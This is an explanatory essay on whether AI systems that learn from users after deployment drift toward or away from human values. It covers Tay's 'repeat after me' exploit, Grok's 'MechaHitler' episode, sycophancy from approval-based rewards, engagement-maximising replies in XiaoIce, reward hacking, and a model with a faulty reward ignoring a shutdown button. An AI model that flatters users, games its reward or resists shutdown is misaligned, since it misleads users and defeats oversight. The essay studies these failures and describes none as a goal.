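# Does learning from people after deployment pull AI toward human values or away from them?

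## What it means for a deployed AI to learn from people

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that produce text a word or part of a word at a time. A company trains and tests a model, then deploys it, which means letting people use it. Users rate the chatbot's answers, complain, thank it, argue with it and tell it about their lives, and some of this affects how the system behaves afterwards. Researchers use the term continual learning for updating a system from new experience after its release. It is an open question whether these updates bring a system closer to what users care about or pass on their vanity and mistakes.

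### How a language model is made

A language model consists mostly of numbers, which engineers call weights. The program uses these numbers and the user's words to calculate a probability for each word that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of "Instead of turning left, she turned", where "right", "around" and "back" could all come next. Because the program can pick any of several plausible words, the same question can get different answers.

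Pre-training gives the weights their first useful values. The developer has the model guess the next word across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of guesses an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct words more probable. The guesses are close to random at first, but they come to reflect grammar, many facts, and how people explain things and insult each other.

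A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it has no tendency to answer questions helpfully until post-training teaches it to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training in two steps. The company first fine-tunes the model on example answers written by people or existing models, which works much like pre-training on a smaller and better set of texts. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the reward signal, usually combines several factors. OpenAI lists whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. The company decides how much each factor counts, and changing that balance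 changes the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions workers from data platforms who choose between answers. So before its public release, a model has already learned a good deal from people, both those whose writing went into pre-training and a much smaller group whom the developer paid for their judgement.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. If someone spends an hour correcting a chatbot's account of the local bus routes, the next person to ask still gets the old routes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) make this complaint about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that solves a hard request today starts from zero when the same request comes back tomorrow. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) extends the complaint to the whole field, where developers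 still improve models mainly offline, from human annotations and simulated tasks, while the deployed model gains nothing from its own encounters. This is a fair description of the weights between updates.

### Retraining, memory and conversation

Users can still shape a released system through three channels, and in late 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use all three.

Retraining changes the model's weights. Suppose someone asks for a recipe for six, gets quantities for two and presses the thumbs-down button. The developer can include that conversation in the next round of training, which makes the next version slightly less likely to ignore the number of guests for everyone who uses it. A thumbs-down is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose. Developers also collect implicit feedback, which they infer from behaviour, such as whether the user kept the answer, asked again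 in an annoyed tone or came back the next day.

The companies' rules on consent differ slightly. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on individual customers' conversations unless they opt out, and on business customers' data only if they opt in, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google trains on Gemini chats while a setting called Keep activity is on. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that human reviewers also read a subset of chats and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve later answers. In 2025, Anthropic asked users of Claude's consumer plans to choose whether it could train on their chats, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*.

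AI companies may train on conversations that users rate, even when they wouldn't train on those conversations otherwise. If a ChatGPT user has opted out of training but presses thumbs-up, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Google treats feedback similarly and collects the last 24 hours of chat with it. Anthropic stores rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. People who rate responses therefore probably have more influence on training than people who don't.

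Companies have mostly retrained deployed models in occasional batches. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year (one of them, in April 2025, made the model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days). Retraining can also be much more frequent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its programming model on how users respond to the model's work. The team turns those responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks that the new version has not got worse on standard tests, and can release it as little as five hours after the last one. Among other things, the team measures whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply.

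Memory stores text about past interactions for the system to read later, without changing the model's weights. A user who once mentioned being vegetarian can then ask for dinner ideas and get meatless ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives this example and describes how the feature developed. In 2024 ChatGPT kept short notes, mostly when users asked it to. A year later OpenAI added a background process that automatically summarizes past chats, and in 2026 the company rebuilt memory around that process. Gemini also draws on past chats when its Memory setting is on. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans and saves topics during a chat, though Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists health, religion and politics among the subjects it skips unless the user allows them. These memories normally affect one user, who can read and delete them, which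 nobody can do with what a model has learned in its weights.

Stored text can still amount to real learning. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that builds memory systems, tested an agent on customer-service tasks for a simulated bank. After each task, the agent wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that" in a store it could search during later tasks. When it was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent that could search the bank's policy documents but kept no memory. When it also saw the correct actions after each failure, the ratio was 2.6. A different model that read the same store also improved, so the lessons were in the text. Unlike feedback from real users, the feedback in this test never contained an error.

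The most ordinary way for a deployed model to learn from people is through the text of the current conversation, which it uses each time it replies. If a user asks for short answers without jargon, the following answers come out shorter and plainer, but the effect is gone in a new chat unless memory saved it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that models often revise their behaviour effectively after seeing a user's follow-up message. It then turns this into a training method, which takes the conversation so far, the model's answer and the user's next message, and trains the model on how it adjusts to that message. With a method like this, a passing complaint in one chat can change the model's weights and so affect everybody's chats.

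### What a system could move toward

Suppose a woman who wants to open a café shows a chatbot her budget, but she has forgotten to include wages. A system that learns from her and many people like her could move in quite different directions.

The AI could move toward her language, picking up her phrases, jokes and swearing. It could move toward her momentary approval. She has worked hard on the budget, so she gives "this is impressive" a thumbs-up and sulks when the AI mentions wages. It could move toward her behaviour, either by copying what people like her do, such as signing a lease before doing the sums, or by doing more of whatever brings her back each evening. Or it could move toward her considered judgement, meaning what she would endorse if she were informed and had time to reflect. She would then want to be told today that wages are missing from the budget, however unpleasant the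 conversation.

"Human values" here means only considered judgement. People make this distinction themselves when they say they wish a friend had told them the truth. Nobody can record considered judgement at the moment of the answer, people who have all thought hard still disagree, and some of them would change their minds again with another week to think. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as whether the task succeeded, what an expert thinks of the answer, or what the user says some time later. A thumbs-up is also a stand-in, and it is much easier to collect.

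*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how poorly approval can track outcomes. A small language model agent handled requests from simulated customers by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. In one test, the judge was a second model that read the customers' reactions, and the customers could see only the conversation, not the database where the agent was supposed to do the work. The judge read the reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The study used simulated customers and very small models, so we shouldn't expect the same figure from ChatGPT. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size, because a user's reaction can't reflect information the user doesn't have.

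### Assimilation and corruption

The assimilation hypothesis is that exposure to people moves a system's behaviour toward their considered judgement. There is a decent case for it. Developers cannot foresee everything people will ask, and users notice failures that no test covered. Users also bring real problems, such as broken code, that flattery cannot fix. Jackson and colleagues argue that "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving" than a benchmark, on which a model can score higher by cheating. A large public also has more kinds of knowledge and more points of view than a few hundred paid raters. On this view, a system that keeps learning from people gradually loses errors its developers left in it, which would remain if it stopped learning at release.

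The corruption hypothesis is that the same exposure moves behaviour away from considered judgement, even without malicious users. Some users are deliberately abusive, but many more are tired, hurried or want agreement. Training on their reactions could produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users who need correction or doubt. OpenAI concedes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Users also have blind spots. If the café owner never finds out that she forgot wages, her feedback won't teach a system about them, however sincere it is.

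Under both hypotheses, AI systems learn from people, but the hypotheses differ on whether this moves the systems toward human values or away from them. The direction may vary by behaviour, so a model could get better at fixing code and worse at delivering bad news during the same month. A system can also come to resemble people without moving toward their values. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. Tay came to sound very much like some of those users, but few of them, on reflection, would have said that its language represented their values.

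Conquerors have sometimes been assimilated by the people they conquered. Norse raiders settled on the lower Seine, and in 911 the Frankish king granted them land there. Within a few generations their descendants, the Normans, were French-speaking Christians. But Norman children learned many things from the people around them that nobody was scoring. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model toward a score, and the model learns whatever the score leaves out only by luck.

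It therefore helps to ask the same four questions of every study, whether it concerns Twitter users or paid raters: who took part, which of their reactions the system recorded, what training rewarded, and what someone filtered out. The answers can matter more than the character of the people involved. OpenAI's consent rules, for example, partly determine who takes part in training ChatGPT. Businesses are mostly absent, while people who rate answers are included even if they have opted out. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at the time, but not whether they regretted it months later. How much that approval affects the model depends on the weight the developer gives it relative to correctness and safety.

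Filtering users' reactions before training on them can decide the outcome almost by itself. In Kongsilp's simulated shopping tests, one version of the model that interpreted these reactions counted polite giving-up ("thanks for trying") as success. Three of the five systems that learned from its choices collapsed after their first night of training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict and discarded the reaction if not. Four of the five systems that learned from this version stayed close to the best achievable result, that of training on the true outcomes, for two weeks. They then got worse, and by day 60 they did no better than systems that had judged their own work. Their training examples were still accurate by then, but there were too few of them.

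## Chatbots that learned from the public: Tay and others

The best-known story about people corrupting an AI is that of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting praise of Hitler. The public record only partly supports the usual account, that Twitter users taught Tay to talk like this. Earlier chatbots had taken their words from the public, some on a far larger scale, and turned out quite differently.

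### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft built Tay to imitate a 19-year-old American woman and to entertain people aged 18 to 24, who could talk to it on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. Its developers started it off with anonymized public data and some lines by professional comedians, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Microsoft already ran a chatbot in China called XiaoIce, which had about 40 million users, and wanted to know whether something similar would appeal to Americans.

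Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, though it isn't clear what this meant. Walker (2016) quotes a developer who told BuzzFeed on launch day that conversation would improve how Tay "can speak to you", and Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. These descriptions sound more like a memory of each user than a system that learns one person's opinions and repeats them to others.

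The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) pieced together the events of 23 March from threads on 4chan, an anonymous forum where some regulars provoke people for fun. The first thread about Tay opened at 11:00. For almost six hours its readers threw abuse at Tay, mostly at random, and laughed at the replies. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered by chance that if a message began with "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next. Five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan.

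Microsoft began deleting Tay's worst posts, but the bot was producing about a hundred a minute, too many for anyone to review before they went out. It stopped tweeting shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after launch. By then it had gained over 50,000 followers and posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016).

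Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. In its first statement, which appears in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), the company attributed the inappropriate replies to the kinds of interactions some people were having with Tay "as it learns". In a second statement, which appears in DW's *A racist machine*, it complained of "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologized in a blog post. *“Not Understanding” was Tay’s Vulnerability?* (Durusau, 2016) reproduces the post's main passage, in which Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability that the post never identified. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and that it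 took full responsibility.

Microsoft's first statement describes a system that learned from bad company. Lee's describes a system that people tricked, which needn't involve any learning.

On 30 March Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during a test. It posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second until the company took it down for good.

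### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies. Anybody could type "repeat after me" and an insult, take a screenshot of the result and pass it around as Tay's opinion. A follow-up post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), argues that the command was left over from ALICE, a free library of hand-written chatbot rules, and that Microsoft's testers should have caught it. The evidence for ALICE is thin, because in the copy that the blog examined, typing "repeat after me" produced a reply telling the user to stop playing word games, and only "repeat this" produced a repetition. But such a blunt command is much more likely to have come from some hand-written rule than from anything Tay could have learned in an afternoon.

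Other tweets echoed the message that Tay was answering. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) describes a user who told Tay that Jews "prolly" carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tay soon posted this as a fact. Tay may not have learned the claim, even though the user hadn't told it to repeat anything. DW quotes a version of the tweet that starts with "Okay", as though Tay was agreeing with somebody. A program that builds its reply from the words it has just received could do this without learning from earlier conversations.

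Some of Tay's tweets probably came from text that Microsoft had collected before the launch. Smerity's *TayAndYou* shows that one apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and argues that many of the replies that drew attention, clever or offensive, were near copies of old tweets. If so, Tay was "toxic before human contact", and Smerity thinks it may never have learned from its conversations at all. Copying old tweets would also explain why, within fifteen hours, Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also posted "i love feminism now". If trolls had successfully taught it, it would probably have taken their side consistently.

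If Tay learned from users, something one person told it would come out later in a conversation with somebody else. In the standard example, a user made some small talk and then asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." IEEE Spectrum treats this as language that Tay had "internalized" from trolls. PromptRiskDB, which carries a case study from a database of attacks on AI systems, also states as fact that Tay repeated abuse unprompted to innocent users.

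The Gervais tweet can't support so strong a conclusion. Exploring Possibility Space treats it as ordinary chatbot nonsense, a well-formed sentence with the wrong names in it, and people on Twitter had been mentioning Hitler for years before Tay existed. Its author at first believed that text planted with "repeat after me" resurfaced in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after looking for an example and finding none.

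Someone with Tay's logs and original data could search both for the offending phrases to settle whether Tay learned them from users. Outsiders have neither, and their guesses conflict. Dennis Mortensen, who ran a company that made a scheduling assistant, guessed in an article kept by the AI Incident Database that Tay kept adding its live conversations to its data. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages, insisted that it was a search engine. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had "learned". People could certainly make Tay post vile things, but it is still unknown whether they changed what it would post to the next person.

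### XiaoIce, the chatbot that behaved

XiaoIce did reuse its conversations with the public. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe how they built it at Microsoft. It launched in China in May 2014 and had attracted 660 million users by July 2018. For each message, it searched a database of past exchanges for up to 400 possible replies, added some from other sources, ranked them all and picked one of the best. The database started with conversations from forums, social networks and news comments. After the launch, the team added XiaoIce's own conversations, which came to more than 30 billion message-reply pairs in four years. 70% of its replies came from these pairs.

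Contact with the public does not seem to be enough to make a chatbot hateful. XiaoIce had far more of it than Tay, yet Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recalls that some of the press called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" chatbot. There are several possible explanations, which are hard to separate because the two bots differed in so many ways.

One difference is that Tay talked mainly in public, while XiaoIce did so only some of the time. XiaoIce ran on Weibo, China's nearest equivalent to Twitter, and users added it to 1.5 million group chats within 72 hours of its launch. But the conversations its makers describe are mostly long and personal, about a failed exam or loneliness at two in the morning. A troll has no audience in those conversations, whereas everyone could see a vile tweet from Tay.

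Perhaps Chinese users were also politer, or more careful because the authorities might be reading. Something close to a test of this came in December 2016, when Microsoft released Zo, an English-language successor to Tay, at first on Kik. Zo refused to discuss politics and religion and, according to IEEE Spectrum, left the conversation with lines like "im better than u bye" if someone kept pressing. It still embarrassed Microsoft occasionally, as when it told a BuzzFeed reporter that the Quran was violent, but it stayed online until 2019. American trolls were still around, and although they may have lost interest, Zo's survival suggests that filters and private channels mattered more than nationality.

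XiaoIce's filters were thorough. Software labelled every exchange, and the team kept only those in which the reply was empathetic and suited the bot's character. They also removed inappropriate content, personal information and spelling mistakes. XiaoIce could answer improper messages with a reply that staff had written. To choose a character, Zhou and colleagues collected the conversations of millions of people and marked each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests. Most of the desired people were young women, so the team designed XiaoIce as an 18-year-old girl. In effect, XiaoIce learned from a public that Microsoft had selected. Tay had filters too, including a canned answer about Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming, but they didn't stop "repeat after me".

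Some of XiaoIce's filters served the Chinese state. When CNN raised the Dalai Lama, the bot answered, "If you like me, why would you talk like this to me?" (*Microsoft’s Chinese chatbot won’t talk about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping*, 2016). The Drum's *Microsoft says it filters topics on its Chinese language bot Xiaoice* (2016) reports that when a user asked about toppling the Communist Party, the bot replied that the user would only take a screengrab. Lui's *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (2016) reports that Microsoft confirmed the filtering but did not clarify whether it covered politically sensitive topics.

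Censorship is a better explanation of why XiaoIce avoided the subject of Tiananmen than of why it didn't abuse people. The censorship was also incomplete. In 2017 the internet company Tencent removed the bot after it reportedly told a user, "My China dream is to go to America" (Business Insider, *Tencent removed Microsoft's Chinese AI chatbot after it posted unpatriotic messages*, 2017). Many of the bot's users may have shared that dream, so a reply can offend a government and still be quite close to what people value.

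XiaoIce's politeness doesn't make it a success for the assimilation hypothesis, though, because its makers measured success by the average number of turns in a conversation, which rose from 5 in 2014 to 23 in 2018. They did average over one to six months, since a bot that drags out a chat with empty questions soon loses its users. But the examples used to train the system to rank replies show what this goal could lead to. Each reply was scored from 0 to 2, depending largely on whether it was likely to end the conversation or keep it going. For the message "I have a pain in my stomach", the reply "Have you been drinking hot water?" scored 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scored 2.

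On reflection, somebody with appendicitis would have wanted a different answer. Zhou and colleagues had similar concerns. They found text conversations that lasted more than a day, warned that users might become addicted, and made the bot break off after 30 minutes so that people would rest.

### Chatbots made of their users' sentences

Chatbots learned from their visitors long before XiaoIce. The British programmer Rollo Carpenter put one called Jabberwacky online in 1997 and later developed it into Cleverbot. Both stored what people typed and reused it. If many visitors had answered "How are you?" with "Fine, and you?", Cleverbot could give that answer to the next person who asked. It had no stock of approved opinions and could repeat a sentence without understanding it.

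Cleverbot picked up jokes, flirting and insults from its visitors, along with a habit of insisting that it was human, because they had told it that they were. When researchers at Cornell University connected two copies of Cleverbot in 2011, the copies were soon arguing about which of them was a robot, and one said it was a unicorn. Hardly any of the visitors who taught Cleverbot to say it was human would have approved of a chatbot making that claim.

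SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot from 2002, let users teach it. A user typed a message and the reply SimSimi should give, and other users could then get that reply. Zhou and colleagues say this feature extended what SimSimi could do, and they used SimSimi as a benchmark for the first version of XiaoIce. The feature also made bullying easy. In 2017, schools and police in Ireland and Northern Ireland warned parents that children were teaching SimSimi insults about named classmates, which it repeated to anyone who typed the child's name. The company blocked the app in Ireland. A teaching feature like this gives the most influence to the people who make the effort to use it, and bullies have a strong motive to do so.

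The clearest account of a bot that learned abuse from a user comes from a hobbyist quoted in Exploring Possibility Space. The hobbyist's chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after going live, and the logs showed that one particularly vicious person was the source. Instead of deleting the bot, its owner left it running to see whether the racism would fade. A few months later, after learning more words from more people, it was much less racist, but it still occasionally said something racist. This is a single anecdote from an online comment, but unlike in the Tay story, the owner could trace the bot's words to the person who supplied them. It also suggests that learning from more people can reduce an abusive user's influence on a bot without quite removing it.

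### Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3

The chatbot Lee Luda offended the public without having learned from trolls. The South Korean company Scatter Lab released it in December 2020 with the character of a 20-year-old student, and about 750,000 people talked to it within three weeks. Users on some forums traded tips for getting it to talk about sex. Others found that it expressed disgust at lesbians and contempt for disabled people. Scatter Lab took it offline in January 2021.

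Lee Luda's replies came from messages written before its release. Scatter Lab had another app, which analysed couples' messages and told them how their relationship was going. The company used billions of these messages to build Lee Luda, which drew its replies from sentences written by women in their twenties. Most of the women didn't know their messages had been used this way, and some of the bot's replies contained what looked like real names and addresses. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company about 103 million won.

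The prejudice in Lee Luda's replies is harder to explain away than Tay's because nobody wrote the messages it learned from to sabotage a chatbot. The messages were private and mostly affectionate, and some presumably contained the things people say about minorities when they think no one else is listening. Excluding trolls might not have prevented the bot's prejudice.

Meta's BlenderBot 3 went public in the United States in August 2022. It could search the internet and remember earlier conversations, and users could mark its replies as good or bad. Within days, reporters had got it to claim that Donald Trump was still president, entertain antisemitic conspiracy theories and call Meta's chief executive creepy. Users hadn't taught it any of this, although the headlines resembled those about Tay. Meta was collecting their feedback for later versions, while its researchers studied how to tell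 helpful users from trolls. The offensive replies came from a model that had already finished training, and some drew on web pages it had just found. Meta reported that users had flagged 0.11% of its messages as inappropriate.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people in public on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI temporarily disabled it. The faulty version had been live for sixteen hours, as long as Tay was.

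xAI explained the episode in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. Late on 7 July, an update accidentally restored some old instructions to the text that Grok reads before it replies. The company experimented with these instructions to find out which of them caused the trouble, and settled on three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these instructions, according to xAI, Grok put fitting in with the earlier posts in a thread ahead of answering responsibly. Where those posts were hateful, its reply was too.

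None of this involved retraining, so Grok's weights hadn't changed in response to the extremists on X. Grok read their posts, as it reads every post it replies to, and had instructions to match them. The company said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and fixed Grok by removing the old code.

xAI's statement may be incomplete. PolitiFact notes that the weekend before, the company had also changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That last line isn't among the three that the company blamed. A company has an obvious reason to blame an accident rather than its own decision, and outsiders couldn't repeat xAI's experiments. Musk partly blamed users, or at least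 Grok's willingness to obey them, calling Grok "too compliant to user prompts", CBS News reported.

Grok and Tay both responded to hostile people with hostility in public, and the developers of both had wanted a bot that was fun to talk to. But Tay had few restraints, whereas xAI had trained Grok to behave responsibly. A few lines of instructions, combined with other people's posts, were enough to override that training. xAI concedes that the instructions led Grok "to ignore its core values in certain circumstances". Grok went back to normal without them, so the training had not been erased.

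### Why the cases are weak evidence

These chatbots are famous because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail. Before Tay, the programmer Rob Dubbin made a Twitter chatbot called Olivia Taters, which also talked like a teenage girl. Ftrain calls it "beloved", but hardly anyone else remembers it. There must have been many more bots like this that chatted with the public for a year or two and shut down when their owners stopped paying for the server.

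The same selection happened within each case. Thousands of people searched Tay's 96,000 tweets for the worst ones, and those survive as screenshots. IEEE Spectrum refers to "a troubling percentage" of abusive messages without giving a number. BlenderBot 3 had both kinds of coverage, and a reader who saw only the headlines would not have guessed that the rate was one in 900.

The cases may also understate some dangers. A chatbot that insults people makes news the same day, but one that slowly becomes more flattering probably won't, because each reply looks harmless and pleases the person who gets it. XiaoIce's answer to the stomach ache caused no scandal. Nor would anyone have a screenshot of a few users quietly voting together to change how a model answers. News reports are much more likely to cover abuse than sycophancy, so they can't show which is the bigger problem.

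The older cases also have little to do with values. People can only corrupt a system that started somewhere near their considered judgement. Cleverbot never had values against racism that users could have removed, and much the same is true of Tay. A current model goes through post-training before the public uses it, so there is much more for users to corrupt, though the model may also be better able to resist. Among these cases, only Grok started from anything comparable, and its weights never changed.

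## The case that continued human correction brings AI closer to human values

Cleverbot and SimSimi reused people's words without trying to work out what those people wanted. Several researchers have argued that a system that does try, and that people can keep correcting, should get closer to their values over time. These researchers propose quite different designs, some of which nobody has built, and some have a low opinion of the others' proposals.

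### Behaviour as evidence

A machine with the wrong goal can pursue it efficiently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded whenever it cleans up dirt. It earns the most reward by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes that a robot learn its goal from people. It describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. In principle, such a system could learn from people's behavior without copying it,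 so people who swear at it wouldn't teach it to swear.

Take the woman with the café budget. Suppose an assistant starts out thinking it equally likely that she wants frank criticism and that she only wants encouragement. It assumes that people who want criticism give a critical answer a thumbs-down 20% of the time, and that people who want encouragement do so 70% of the time. It tells her that she forgot wages, and she presses thumbs-down. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants criticism is now

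(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.22.

A second thumbs-down would bring it down to 8%. If she had pressed thumbs-up the first time, it would have risen to 73%.

At 22% the assistant could easily be wrong, so it has good reason to ask her which she prefers. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, has built a wider proposal for safe AI around this idea. A machine that is unsure of its goal can treat an order to stop as evidence that it was about to do something bad, while one that is certain has nothing to gain from being interrupted. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley) gives an example of the hoped-for behaviour. A machine that has decided to cover the universe in paperclips would first ask people whether they want that, and change its plans when everyone objected.

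The game also gives people a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that started with no knowledge of the human's preferences would conclude from this that staples were probably much more valuable and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 in all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to behave a little unnaturally in front of a machine that learns from them.

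### When the machine misreads people

The calculation about the café owner depends on the 20% and 70% figures being accurate. Suppose that on reflection she would want the truth, but she presses thumbs-down on 70% of critical answers because bad news stings. After ten critical answers, with seven thumbs-down and three thumbs-up, the assistant calculates a 0.3% probability that she wants criticism. It is then almost certain that she doesn't want criticism, which is false, and it no longer has much reason to ask her.

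With an accurate model, the assistant would know that thin-skinned people who want the truth press the button just as often as people who want only encouragement. It would then learn nothing from her ratings, stay at 50%, and look for other evidence, such as whether she added wages to the budget.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a mistake in such a machine can do, although the mistake here is in the machine's reward formula, not in its model of how people choose. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows how the gamble will turn out and gives advice, which a correctly programmed machine follows. But one machine in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it scores the disaster as +54 and gambles regardless of the advice. The disaster therefore happens 5% of the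 time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 the human can gain at best.

An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey that either. Carey then forces the machine to obey the switch, and the human can benefit again. This stops working once the machine has a way to avoid the places where people can press the switch. Carey calls the theorems about uncertain machines "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

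A related objection is called fully updated deference. Under the theory, a machine that expects to learn nothing more from people has no reason to let them correct it. This is dangerous unless the machine has understood them.

Later work has looked at how accurate a machine's model of people needs to be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard assumptions before a machine wrongly infers what people want. A follow-up, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that the standard assumptions are wrong in most applications. It also cites experiments in which a wrong model caused large errors that shrank as the model improved.

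Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a machine can't work out both what people want and how they choose from their behaviour alone. The café owner's clicks, for example, fit an easily hurt woman who wants the truth and a calm one who wants praise equally well. Somebody therefore has to give the machine assumptions about human weakness that it can't learn from behaviour.

People can make up for a robot's poor model of them by teaching it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) paired various simulated people with robots in a simulated kitchen, where some robots had the right model of their partner and others had the wrong one. When the person acted in a way that showed which recipe they wanted, the pair made the right one at least 75% of the time, and usually over 95%, whatever model the robot had. When the person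 made no effort to teach and sometimes slipped up, the pair succeeded only 36% to 48% of the time, even if the robot's model was correct.

These results are more encouraging for systems that a patient expert corrects all day than for systems that learn from a thumbs-down button, which most people probably press because they are annoyed. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) also gives developers a reason for caution, because it proves that a human who is teaching, paired with a robot that takes behaviour literally, does better than a human who is not teaching, paired with a robot that treats all behaviour as teaching.

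### Cheap mistakes and frequent retraining

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, makes an argument that doesn't require a machine to be unsure of its goal. In *Low stakes alignment*, he considers a world in which no single decision by an AI, or small group of decisions, matters very much. Developers then don't have to foresee every tricky case. When something new comes up, the system behaves badly for a while, people judge what it did, and the developers retrain it on those judgements. As long as each mistake does little harm, the system can adapt without doing much harm overall.

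Christiano expresses this as a bound on the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The loss should then grow no faster than ρk√T. If ρ and k are both 1, and we ignore a constant, the bound is about 10 after 100 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After 10,000 decisions it is about 100, or 0.01 per decision. The system never stops making mistakes, but the average loss per decision keeps shrinking. Retraining more often makes k smaller, so for the same number of users, Cursor's five-hour cycle gives a much lower bound than an update every few months.

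The argument holds only when the stakes are low, as they are for a chatbot that suggests recipes. The stakes are higher when someone signs a ten-year lease because a chatbot praised their budget, since the next version will come too late to help them. Christiano also requires that AI systems can't corrupt their own training or seize resources before people have time to retrain them.

The argument also needs human judgements that track how good the AI's decisions are. The derivation starts by supposing that developers can calculate this exactly, which Christiano says they can't hope to do. The low-stakes setting is meant to isolate this difficulty so that researchers can work on it. Christiano warns that even with low-stakes decisions, things can "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Flattery would fit this description fairly well, though people may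 also enjoy it.

Finally, retraining has to outpace drift. Mathematicians can prove the bound for bowl-shaped problems, where going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Training a neural network isn't a problem of this kind, but Christiano expects a similar bound to hold and knows of no experiments that contradict it.

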